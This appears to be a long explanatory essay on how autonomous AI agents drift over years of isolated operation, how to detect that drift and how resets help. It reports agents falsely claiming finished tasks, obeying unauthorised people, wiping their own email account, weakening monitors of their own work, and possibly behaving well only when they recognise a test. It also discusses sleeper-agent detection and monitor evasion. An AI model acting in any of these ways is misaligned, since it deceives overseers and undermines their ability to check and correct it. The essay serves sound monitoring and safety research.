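NASA launched the Deep Impact probe in January 2005 for a six-month mission to a comet, then kept using it for eight more years. By 2013, controllers communicated with it only about once a week. According to a notice on the mission's website, quoted by Lakdawalla (2013) in *Deep Impact in trouble*, the last communication was on 8 August and contact was lost between 11 and 14 August.

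Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, told Clark (2013), in *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*, that running the craft for years past its design lifetime had caused an overflow in its on-board time, which made the computer reboot repeatedly. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) gives the exact cause as unknown but mentions a potential problem with the way the computer recorded time. This could have left the craft unable to control its orientation. Its antennas would then have pointed away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun, and the cold would have ruined the battery and the propulsion system. The explanation is a reconstruction because nobody could examine the craft.

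A counter overflows when it runs out of digits, as when a car's mileage display passes 999,999 and returns to zero. A 32-bit counter can hold 2³² values, so one that counted tenths of a second from the start of 2000 would have overflowed after 4,971 days, on 11 August 2013. That matches the date of the loss, but JPL didn't describe the counter in its announcement, so the match is only suggestive.

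Unlike the Patriot's growing clock error, an overflow gives no warning, because the clock works correctly until it overflows. Restarting doesn't help if the computer returns to the same impossible date, and if A'Hearn was right, the restarts themselves became the failure.

Deep Impact's long record of success would have been misleading. By August 2013, it had run for about 103 months without this failure. Someone who assumed a constant monthly risk could have been 95 per cent confident that it was below 2.9 per cent, since a craft at higher risk would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. But if the clock overflowed, the risk was zero until the month of the overflow, when it rose to 100 per cent.

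In 2004, the Mars rover Spirit temporarily lost communication because its memory had filled up and its computer kept resetting. Prokop judged that a reboot would not have solved the problem. Learning agents have similar limits, such as the maximum length of a notes file or the capacity of a disk.

### What interstellar probes would need

A radio signal takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, so a probe there could not wait for instructions from Earth. Hein and Baxter expect its AI to handle course corrections, maintenance, upgrades and faults by itself during the flight, and then to manage a complicated arrival.

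Hein and Baxter's simplest design, the "Explorer", would carry out a mission that people had planned in detail. It could use a network trained before launch to recognise objects, and a search program to schedule its work. The program's goals would be set in advance and never change. This would prevent one source of goal drift, but Hein and Baxter expect such a probe to adapt poorly to anything new.

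They express this as a weighted average of the AI's expected reward across different environments and goals. They assume that an AI trained for the solar system would earn almost nothing in an environment unlike it. If it earns 0.9 in familiar conditions and zero in others, it scores 0.72 when 80 per cent of the conditions it meets are familiar, but 0.09 when only 10 per cent are. The assumption is probably too harsh, because a network usually keeps some of its skill when conditions differ only slightly.

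An Explorer could also make its own spare parts and tools. Hein and Baxter point out that a useful change can shorten the mission. For example, a probe might build a larger opening for its telescope to get sharper images. The addition could shift the craft's centre of mass, making it use more fuel and run out sooner, and a test of the telescope alone would not reveal this.

A more advanced probe, the "Philosopher", would design its own research in places nobody had been able to describe. It would still have to respect limits such as planetary protection, the avoidance of contaminating other worlds. It would have to decide what counts as contamination on a world unlike any its designers knew, so its goal would depend on concepts that could change as it learned.

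Alex Ellery of Carleton University reviewed the AI available for interstellar missions, and Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* summarises his conclusions. Ellery thinks existing AI could mostly handle navigation during the cruise, but exploring another star system would need abilities close to a human's. A craft that flies for a century or more would also have to repair itself. Unless researchers solve these problems, he expects at most a rapid flyby with a probe that needs no repairs.

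Ellery's main worry about learning is that an interstellar probe won't have enough data. He writes that neural networks "cannot learn from single examples and require large datasets". He suggests combining them with symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit logical rules. Symbolic systems are predictable but break down easily when they have too much to do, while networks can adapt but reach their answers in ways people can't easily see.

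Language models, which are not Ellery's main concern, can act on a single example if it is in their context. This ability would help an isolated probe, but it could also let one misleading event set a habit, as a single accepted cheat often did in Vaid's experiments. A probe that learned the wrong lesson from a rare event might go decades before another one corrected it.

A probe that cruised for a century would collect a vast record of routine flight and no data about arrival. If it kept training on that record, it might lose the skills it needed at its destination.

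The Universe Today journalist also speculates that isolation might make a ship's computer break down, as it can a person. The idea does not appear in the quoted parts of Ellery's review, and the article offers no evidence of it in any machine.

### Six agents on a chat server

Agents built on language models have much shorter records than spacecraft and have had far more human involvement. In February 2026, for the paper *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues connected six agents to a chat server and email and gave each its own virtual computer, which ran around the clock. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

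The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that stores an agent's character, instructions and long-term notes in text files and loads several of them at every turn. It also keeps daily logs and, before condensing the context, prompts the agent to save anything important. An agent could edit any of these files, including its own instructions.

OpenClaw woke the agents every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and let them schedule jobs for particular times, so they could act without a person. But they rarely used either feature to pursue a goal by themselves. People started most of their actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did this even after its owner had told it to act alone. At the station, an agent like this would get stuck as soon as it had a question.

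Simple instructions also needed many corrections from people. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly answered the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. They first asked it to find a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. This took several days, and an agent without human contact would have kept sending replies.

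The study describes 11 cases, most of them failures. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent with a different owner, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its email account instead. It asked for confirmation and went ahead, which cut off its own access to its mail. It did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

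In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Such reports would be especially harmful at the station, because a false entry like "oil changed" would become part of the next day's memory and no one would be there to check it against the engine.

None of this measures drift, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not estimate how often failures happened or test the agents against a baseline as the days passed. The harness also changed. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an update to OpenClaw on 10 February fixed the problem. Someone who counted the jobs completed each day might have mistaken the effect of this fix for growing independence in the agents.

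### An agent's account of its first six months

*Drift* (Bob, 2026) is a blog post that an agent called Bob published on 3 March 2026, after what the agent describes as six months of autonomous operation. Bob's website still gave the period as "5+ months", because an earlier session had stored that figure instead of the starting date.

The post lists other things that had gone out of date, including descriptions of how the software worked and time limits that had suited fewer tasks. Bob partly blames the number of writers, because different sessions, harnesses and models all edit the same files without knowing what the others have changed. The post's remedy is to store each fact once and calculate anything that depends on it. For example, the right number of months can always be calculated from a stored starting date.

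This is an anecdote written by the system it describes, and nobody else appears to have checked most of it. The post mentions more than 300 sessions in one place and uses "4,400+" as an example of a session count in another, though the two numbers may count different things. Even if it is accurate, the post is about stale records and settings. It doesn't report that Bob's goals changed or that Bob rewrote its own instructions.

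Bob also had human help. It had begun to describe its harnesses as past "eras", although it was still using all of them, and a person called Erik corrected it. At the station, the mistake could have stayed in the files, and later sessions might have stopped using equipment that still worked.

### Causes that these records mix together

The AI Village has a longer public record, starting in April 2025, but people regularly give its agents new goals and messages, and new agents have joined them. If an agent there behaves differently after a year, the cause might be drift in its notes, a different task, advice from a person or the influence of newer agents. In other long runs, a change of model could also change behaviour.

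These causes can also cancel each other out. Suppose drift in an agent's notes adds 4 percentage points to its error rate over a year, while a model upgrade removes 4. The recorded error rate will not change, and the owner may conclude that the agent is stable. If the agent is then sent somewhere nobody can upgrade it, only the drift will continue.

Simulations such as Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, avoid some of this confusion because researchers can start many runs from the same point and keep people out of them. The Village has only one history, so nobody can tell which of its events would happen again in a second run. Keeping an unedited copy of the agent, as in SEABENCH, is another way to separate causes, but none of these public runs kept one alongside the working agent.

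A single good run would also prove little about the next ten years. If an agent works for 20 months without a serious failure, and its risk of one is constant, that risk could still be as high as 14 per cent a month at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that risk, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 1 in 64 million. Showing with the same confidence that it had at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years would take about 284 years of running without a serious failure.

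An owner could collect those years quickly by running 284 identical stations for one year, but the calculation would still assume that the risk is the same in the ninth year as in the first. Deep Impact failed in its ninth year, so 284 copies of it would all have passed a one-year test.

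## Detecting drift when nobody is watching

No test before departure can show that an agent will behave well for ten years, so the weather station would have to check for drift as it happens. Every method compares the agent today with a stored record of how it used to be. The record can cover its files, its answers to set questions, its decisions, its habits or the numbers inside its network.

### Comparing files with stored fingerprints

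The simplest check uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short number called a fingerprint. Changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint. Before leaving, the owner stores the fingerprints of the weights, the instructions and the harness somewhere the agent can't write to. Every morning, a small program recalculates them and compares them with the stored copies. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a random change has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of going unnoticed, which is effectively zero.

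This check works only for files that should never change. The notes file changes every day, so its fingerprint would always differ. Matching fingerprints also don't show how the agent behaves. An agent with intact weights would pass every morning even if its notes file contained the line "Ignore low-oil alarm".

Fingerprints can still protect the history of the notes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs and versioned policies among the things that make an agent accountable. In one common kind of tamper-evident log, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint recorded after it. If the latest fingerprint is also stored where the agent can't alter it, the agent can't hide when the word "frost" disappeared, though it can still write a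 false entry.

### Replaying fixed tests

A second program could give the agent the same situations every month and compare its responses with those from the first day. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses a very simple version of this, inserting easy questions such as "What is the capital of France?" into a model's work and comparing the answers with four stored ones. An agent that ignored the oil alarm would still answer these questions correctly, so the station would need tests about alarms, fires and missing readings.

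The agent must take these tests with its current notes loaded, but the tests must not end up in its notes. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this by copying the agent's state, questioning the copy and then discarding it. They did this at 12 points in a long coding session, and gave the same questions to models that had seen only meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a reply sounds like a standard assistant, the scores of 17 of 23 models changed by at least 0.30. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

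The result depends on which model scores the answers. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions and used five models as judges, the average change was a rise according to some judges' scores and a fall according to others'. A change in tone is also very different from a change in goals. In these sessions the shift appeared early and then declined slightly, so it didn't build up over time.

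In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) worked out how small a change such a test can detect. He wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed, and put them to every model twice. As expected, the two sets of answers from an unchanged model differed only by chance. The smallest drop in good answers that the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points where a model almost always gave the good answer, and 6.5 to 11 points where answers varied more.

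Most of the noise came from the model's own randomness, so asking more questions would help more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Rare faults need especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model.

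### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan also produced drift on purpose by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B on partly harmful medical advice, then compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the share of good answers about seeking resources fell.

| Harmful share of the training data | Fall when the model reasons first | Fall when it answers directly |
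|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The 75 per cent copy would have passed a test that let it reason, although its direct answers had changed a great deal. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, hid about four-fifths of that copy's drift. The reasoning didn't contain bad intentions that the model then covered up. Reasoning may have hidden the drift because the harmful examples contained none, so training on them mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning.

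If the station's harness shortened the agent's reasoning to save power in winter, drift that years of tests had missed could suddenly affect its behaviour. The monthly tests should therefore run both with and without reasoning.

### Comparing decisions with a reference copy

Fixed tests cover only the situations that someone anticipated. Comparing the agent with a reference copy, which is a stored and unchanged version of it, can detect drift in situations as they arise. The harness gives the copy the same instrument readings as the working agent and compares what each would do. If the weights are frozen, the reference copy is the same network with the notes from the first day.

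*DriftGuard* (2026) scores the differences by checking whether memory has changed the agent's choice of tool, the details it gives the tool, or the order of its steps. It then separately checks whether the change affects safety or the outcome of the task. At the station, the working agent might silence the alarm while the copy reads the oil gauge, which is a different choice of tool. Deciding whether the difference matters would require simulating the engine for the next few hours.

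The comparison should use the agent's actions, because its words can mislead. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe agents that refused a harmful request in writing and then began to carry it out. Their proposed remedy checks each action against the agent's stated intention and stops the agent from endlessly repeating the same tool call. It caught the violations in recorded failures and raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, but they had not yet tried it on running agents.

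A different model makes a poor reference for detecting drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared two Llama models with GPT-4.1 using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. The Llama models' divergence from GPT-4.1 settled at about 15.0 and 17.5. Those gaps were large but did not keep growing, so they mostly show that the models differ from GPT-4.1, and only a lasting rise would suggest drift.

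Like the fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues proposed, a reference copy shares the agent's original blind spots and knows nothing about the site.

### Counting actions

The station could also keep statistics on what the agent does each day. Suppose the agent normally spends 20 minutes a day checking the engine, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the average falls to 16 minutes, most individual days will still look normal.

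The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. In this case, the running total C changes each day according to

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + 20 − minutes today − 2)

The 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually set at half the change the owner wants to detect. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero. If the agent averages 16 minutes, the total rises by about 2 a day. The table compares two thresholds for the total with a rule based on one day at a time. It assumes that the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve.

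| Alarm rule | False alarms in ten years | Average days to notice a fall to 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Any day below 8 minutes | 4.9 | 44 |
| Running total above 20 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Running total above 40 | 0.03 | 20 |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but cuts false alarms by a factor of about 150.

Real records are harder to test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's successive outputs depend on one another, so a test may need to check whether today's result is unusual given the previous ones. The station's engine checks would also vary with the seasons, so a test would need to compare a January day with other January days.

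These tests can perform badly when moved to a new model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A plain threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations with no drift. For Llama, the threshold was nearly useless because it raised an alarm in 61 per cent of drifting conversations and 50 per cent of stable ones.

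Action statistics revealed the change in Fernandez's simulation, but they can't cover emergencies that haven't happened yet.

### Reading the network's activations

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to character traits. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

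To find a direction for honesty, researchers gave a model five instructions to be honest and five to be dishonest, each followed by the same 30 questions. They averaged the activations for each set of instructions, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction d. During further training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations to get h. The honesty reading is h · d, and its change from the start shows how far the model has moved along that direction.

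A program then used the seven changes to estimate how often the model would give harmful answers. Of the 468 saved versions from new training runs, 217 were dangerous by Nghiem and colleagues' definition. The monitor missed 4 of them and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones.

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. *CANARY* (2026), by contrast, reports that internal changes come before visible ones and that its method can detect training data with only 1 per cent harmful content. Kaplan's results suggest that both can be right, depending on how one tests behaviour. When 75 per cent of the data was harmful, the power-seeking reading had made 71 per cent of its full shift. The model's direct answers had shifted about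 as much, but the answers it gave after reasoning had shifted far less.

A change in a reading isn't necessarily bad. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, but it didn't make the model behave worse. Nghiem and colleagues found that the pattern across all seven readings distinguished harmful from harmless training better than the size of the movement did.

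With frozen weights, a fixed prompt without the agent's notes would produce essentially the same activations for ten years, so the monitor would have to load the current notes before taking a reading. The prompts would also have to stay the same, because a reading taken during ordinary work could change just because the day's work was different. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' positions along a direction associated with their usual assistant character and found that position depended mostly on the latest message. Technical questions kept models close to that character, while talk about feelings or the model's own nature moved them away from it.

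### Baselines that follow the drift

All these methods need a baseline. Updating it automatically allows for changes in the station's conditions, but can also hide slow drift. Suppose the daily engine check gets shorter by one minute a year, falling from 20 minutes to 10 over ten years. If the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it lags behind the agent by about 15 days. In that time the check shortens by only 0.04 minutes, far below the CUSUM allowance of 2, so CUSUM never detects the drift, even after the check has halved.

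With a fixed baseline of 20 minutes, the same test would usually raise an alarm after about two years. It would also raise an alarm if the agent found a quicker way to do the same check.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that shared answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A fixed baseline kept flagging the agents as they learned the new answers, while a moving baseline of the latest 200 rounds avoided this. The moving baseline caught one agent's shift to useless replies when it happened over 10 rounds. When the shift took 800 rounds, the system mostly stayed within its control limits while the other agents' accuracy fell.

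Researchers have proved that after a sudden lasting change, a monitor with a moving baseline is more likely than usual to raise an alarm, but only until the new behaviour fills the baseline's window. Adding up deviations with CUSUM doesn't avoid the problem if the baseline still moves. They suspect that no monitor can both accept all genuine learning and catch all harmful drift. The proof assumes independent observations, which real agents don't provide, but the basic difficulty doesn't depend on that assumption.

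I think the station should use a moving baseline, which can catch sudden faults such as a broken sensor, and a fixed one that covers only the few habits that must never change.

### False alarms over ten years

A daily test that wrongly raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time will do so about 36 times in ten years. This would be a nuisance with people around, but at the station an alarm can only trigger an automatic response, so each false alarm might make the agent lose useful learning or stop work.

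If errors are independent, requiring three alarms in a row reduces the expected number of false alarms to 3,648 × 0.01³, or about 0.004 in ten years. But *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated, and errors in the station's daily tests would be too. If a false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of recurring the next day, false alarms will satisfy the rule on about nine days in ten years, more than 2,000 times as often as if they were independent.

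The rule also delays the detection of real drift:

| Share of days on which the test notices the fault | Average wait for one alarm | Average wait for three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 days | 3.7 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 14 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 1,110 days |

A fault that appears on one day in ten, perhaps only in hard frost, could go unnoticed for three years. If it appeared exactly every other day, the rule would never detect it.

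A better response to a single alarm is to run a longer, different test on the same day. If the second test also has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first, both tests will give a false alarm on the same day only about 0.4 times in ten years, and a real fault won't have to persist for three days. Repeating the first test would achieve much less, for the same reason that repeated inspections can keep missing the same fault.

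### The Agent Stability Index

An owner could combine many measures into one number. Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that averages 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Consistency of responses counts for 30 per cent, use of tools for 25, coordination between agents for 25, and limits on behaviour for 20. The index covers 50 interactions at a time and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three periods in a row.

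Rath's figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from real agents. In these simulations, drifting systems complete 50.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones, and drift typically appears after 73 interactions. The simulation was designed to imitate models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and its rates of decline depend on its assumptions. The paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, which could suggest field data, but its methods section describes only simulations. The index is a proposal for what to measure, and its figures are not evidence of how fast agents drift.

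The index would also suit the station badly. One of its measures is how often people have to step in, which would always be zero. Three others concern coordination between agents, and the station has only one. Together these four measures make up almost 32 per cent of the index. If their scores stayed at 1, the other eight would have to fall to an average of 0.63 before the index dropped below 0.75.

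Averaging can hide a serious fault even when every measure works. If one measure of behavioural limits fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Kaplan saw this in a trial run, where the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change although two had clearly shifted.

### Correcting an agent during its work

Some monitors try to correct an agent as soon as it strays. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervising model to do this for agents that answer questions by searching. In a typical fault, an agent kept looking up the same film after finding the name of an actress in it, which was all it needed.

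After each step, the supervisor quickly estimates whether advice would change the result. If it seems likely to, the supervisor reasons at length and writes the advice. To train it, Shen and colleagues took half-finished searches, tried several pieces of advice at the same point in each, and compared the results with what happened when the agent carried on alone.

The trained supervisor raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100, with fewer than one intervention per task. The same model without this training raised it by 1.8 points. When the untrained model supervised a team of five agents, it stepped in at every handover, which lowered the team's score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of steps. The trained version raised the team's score by 5.3 points.

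A supervisor can therefore make an agent worse if nobody has checked its advice. Training this one required questions with known answers, and each single-agent search took only about six steps. The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may have come from better suggestions about where to search. Nobody has shown that such a supervisor can detect a habit that took years to form. A frozen supervisor could at least compare each day's plan with the original instructions and flag any plan to silence an alarm without checking the gauge.

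### Monitors that go out of date

A monitor can stop working because the agent it watches has changed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with probes, small programs that read a model's activations to detect things like harmful requests or private information. Duan trained probes on two models, changed the models and checked whether the unchanged probes still worked.

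Storing the weights with less precision to save memory caused a large drop in a probe's accuracy in about 2 per cent of cases, but further training did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. The probes for private information were affected most. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

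In most of Duan's cases the information was still in the network but had moved. He could repair a probe by running the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and calculating how the activations had shifted. This needs no human labels, and it fixed all 111 probes that needed repair in his test. An isolated agent could make this repair automatically if it kept the old version. The repair lets a probe read what the network now contains, but it doesn't show that those contents are still sound.

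Some evidence suggests that trait directions last longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in a model's original training could still change the behaviour of the finished model. However, the alarm threshold can become wrong even when the direction still represents the same trait. When Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on models trained with a different method, the monitor still ranked most versions correctly by danger, but at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, so an owner has to set it up while the agent is known to be sound.

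A frozen judge has the opposite problem, because it stays the same when the world changes. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, agents that never updated their stored answers stayed nearly perfect on questions with permanent answers, but their accuracy fell to about 20 per cent on questions whose answers changed. Similarly, a reference copy at the station could still judge whether an engine needs oil, but it might flag as wrong every adjustment the agent had made for a sensor that failed in the fourth year.

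A frozen judge is useful for measuring change, though. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. A frozen judge is therefore best at marking fixed tests with lasting answers and worst at reviewing daily decisions.

Kaplan could separate harmful drift from the ordinary effects of training because he had a second model that had received the same amount of training, but on correct advice. The station has no such model. It could train a copy on its own records, but nobody would be there to confirm which records were correct.

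### Recognising tests and weakening monitors

An agent that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Two judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. He found as much drift on the most test-like questions as on the others, so he saw no sign that the resemblance affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out.

The station could make its tests more realistic by replaying data from real days. The harness would copy the agent's state, feed the copy old instrument readings and insert a low-oil alarm. The readings would have to fit the date and the recent notes, because a July temperature in a January log would show the agent that it was being tested.

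A monitor also has to be independent of the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, ABC News reported. An agent at the station might do this without bad intentions, for example by switching off a monitor to save power or deleting the test results when the disk was full.

Independence between monitors also matters. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, only 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as using the same model or the same faulty sensor, about 5 per cent of faults will get past both.

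The safest arrangement is probably a simple monitor on a separate computer, with its own clock and power supply and a direct connection to the oil gauge. The agent could read the monitor's alarms but not change its program. The monitor would not depend on log entries like "oil checked", which the agent writes itself. But the agent also couldn't repair the monitor, so if the sensor failed in the third year, the monitor could give false readings for the remaining seven.

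## Trials of resets and rollbacks

At the weather station, a drift alarm can only trigger an automatic remedy. The simplest is to return some or all of the agent to an earlier state. In tests on small networks that learn from rewards, repeated resets often raise the final score. With language-model agents, the benefit depends heavily on how good the erased state was.

### Resetting networks that learn from rewards

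Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that fit their early experience so closely that later learning suffers. In an extreme demonstration, they collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot and trained its network on them 100,000 times. They then resumed ordinary training, but the network had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

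A failing agent's stored experience can still be useful. The researchers gave the data collected by one such agent to a fresh network, which quickly approached the best possible score.

The remedy is to reset the weights in the last few layers, or in the whole network, to random numbers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer of past experience. The table shows the gain in average score from resets for three learning algorithms, comparing each algorithm's best settings with resets to its best settings without them.

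| Task | What each reset erased | Steps between resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 26% |
| Simulated robots, using position readings | Whole network | 200,000 | 31% |
| Simulated robots, using images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 34% |

The score drops after each reset because the reset layers start with random weights and control the agent before they have been trained. The network then relearns from the buffer. On an easy running task, it returned to its old score within a few thousand steps but gained nothing overall, while on harder tasks it eventually exceeded its old score. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

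These resets restore a network's ability to learn but not its original behaviour. Its later behaviour depends on the data in the buffer. In these experiments a simulator supplied correct rewards, but if the station's buffer held a year of readings from a clogged rain gauge, a reset network would learn the same errors from them.

A reset also erases older skills if the buffer no longer covers them. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks. After learning to sweep an object into a hole, the network could not learn to push an object past a wall, although a fresh network could. The researchers therefore reset the learner before each task and trained a second network to copy both the learner's new skill and stored examples from earlier tasks.

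On a difficult series of tasks, ordinary continued training left success on new tasks 50 percentage points below that of a fresh network, and success on old tasks fell by 50 points. With resets and copying, these losses were 4 points and 1 point. A method that stored old examples without ever resetting the learner also prevented forgetting, but its success on new tasks was 51 points below a fresh network's. The experimenters knew when each task ended, whereas the station's seasons have no clear boundaries.

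### Avoiding the drop after a reset

A temporary drop in performance is dangerous for a machine that can damage itself. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, tested resets on simulated robots that had to reach targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Ordinary resets improved the score slightly but sharply increased the total penalties for entering hazards, because they erased what the network had learned about which places to avoid.

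One alternative to an ordinary reset uses two networks and resets them in turn, so that one always has some training. Each network proposes an action, and the software tends to choose the one that the longer-trained network rates more highly. When a simulated humanoid was learning to run, an ordinary reset returned its performance to beginner level, but the paired networks showed no large drop. The pair also received far lower penalties for hazards than a single network with ordinary resets.

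In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) prevent a newly reset network from controlling the agent. One network acts while a second learns from the recorded experience. After a fixed interval the second network takes over, and the software resets the first. On four simulated robot tasks, the average score over all of training was 38 per cent higher than without resets, 12 per cent higher than with ordinary resets and 6 per cent higher than with Kim and colleagues' method. The 6 per cent advantage is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of averages for some tasks.

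Two smaller networks with the same total number of weights as a single ordinary network did about as well as the full-sized pair. When the researchers stopped the resets after 400,000 of a million steps, performance later declined.

A network can also regain plasticity without having anything erased. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) freeze a network's last layers and add two identical sets of new random ones. They add the output of one new set, subtract the output of the other, and train only the first. If the old layers output 7 and each new set outputs 2, the total is 7 + 2 − 2 = 7, so behaviour doesn't change until training alters the first set. In the game Phoenix, this doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving. It made no difference in Assault, where the agent had to discover that an action it had never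 needed was now useful. The method would also preserve bad habits, because it keeps everything the agent has learned.

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, move each neuron only part of the way back to a random state:

new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × random weights

The fraction r is largest for the neurons that contribute least to current learning. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot ran for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground changed every 20 million. Partial resets were the only method that avoided a lasting collapse in all 15 runs, but the size of this advantage depends on how large a drop counts as a collapse. Every all-or-nothing reset method collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs when smaller drops were included, but two of those methods also had no collapses when only larger drops counted.

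This way of choosing neurons could be risky at the station because it measures a neuron's usefulness by how strongly the current data would change its weights. After nine years without a fire, the neurons behind the fire response might score low and be among the first to fade.

Real sensors are also noisier than most simulations. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random errors to the observations or movements of simulated robots in three tasks. Resets every 200,000 steps helped in the two harder tasks but not in the easiest one. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resetting grew with noise in the observations but not with noise in the movements. But at the highest level of observation noise, resets no longer helped the humanoid robot.

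The added errors averaged zero, so a network that gave equal weight to old and new data could in principle learn to filter them out. Resets would not correct for a clogged rain gauge, however many were done, because its errors are always in the same direction.

### Wiping and editing a language model's notes

If a language-model agent's weights are frozen, a reset can clear only its context, notes and other files. Clearing the context helps with drift that comes from the recent conversation, as Arike and colleagues found with their fund-manager agents. The station already clears the context every night, so the harder question is what to do with the notes.

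In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues placed 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island, with blocks to move and no assigned task. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and restored the island but kept the agent's notes. After 30 hours, the researchers gave these agents one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents whose notes were blank, which amounts to a test of a complete memory wipe.

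| Result | With 30 hours of notes | With blank notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | More than half |

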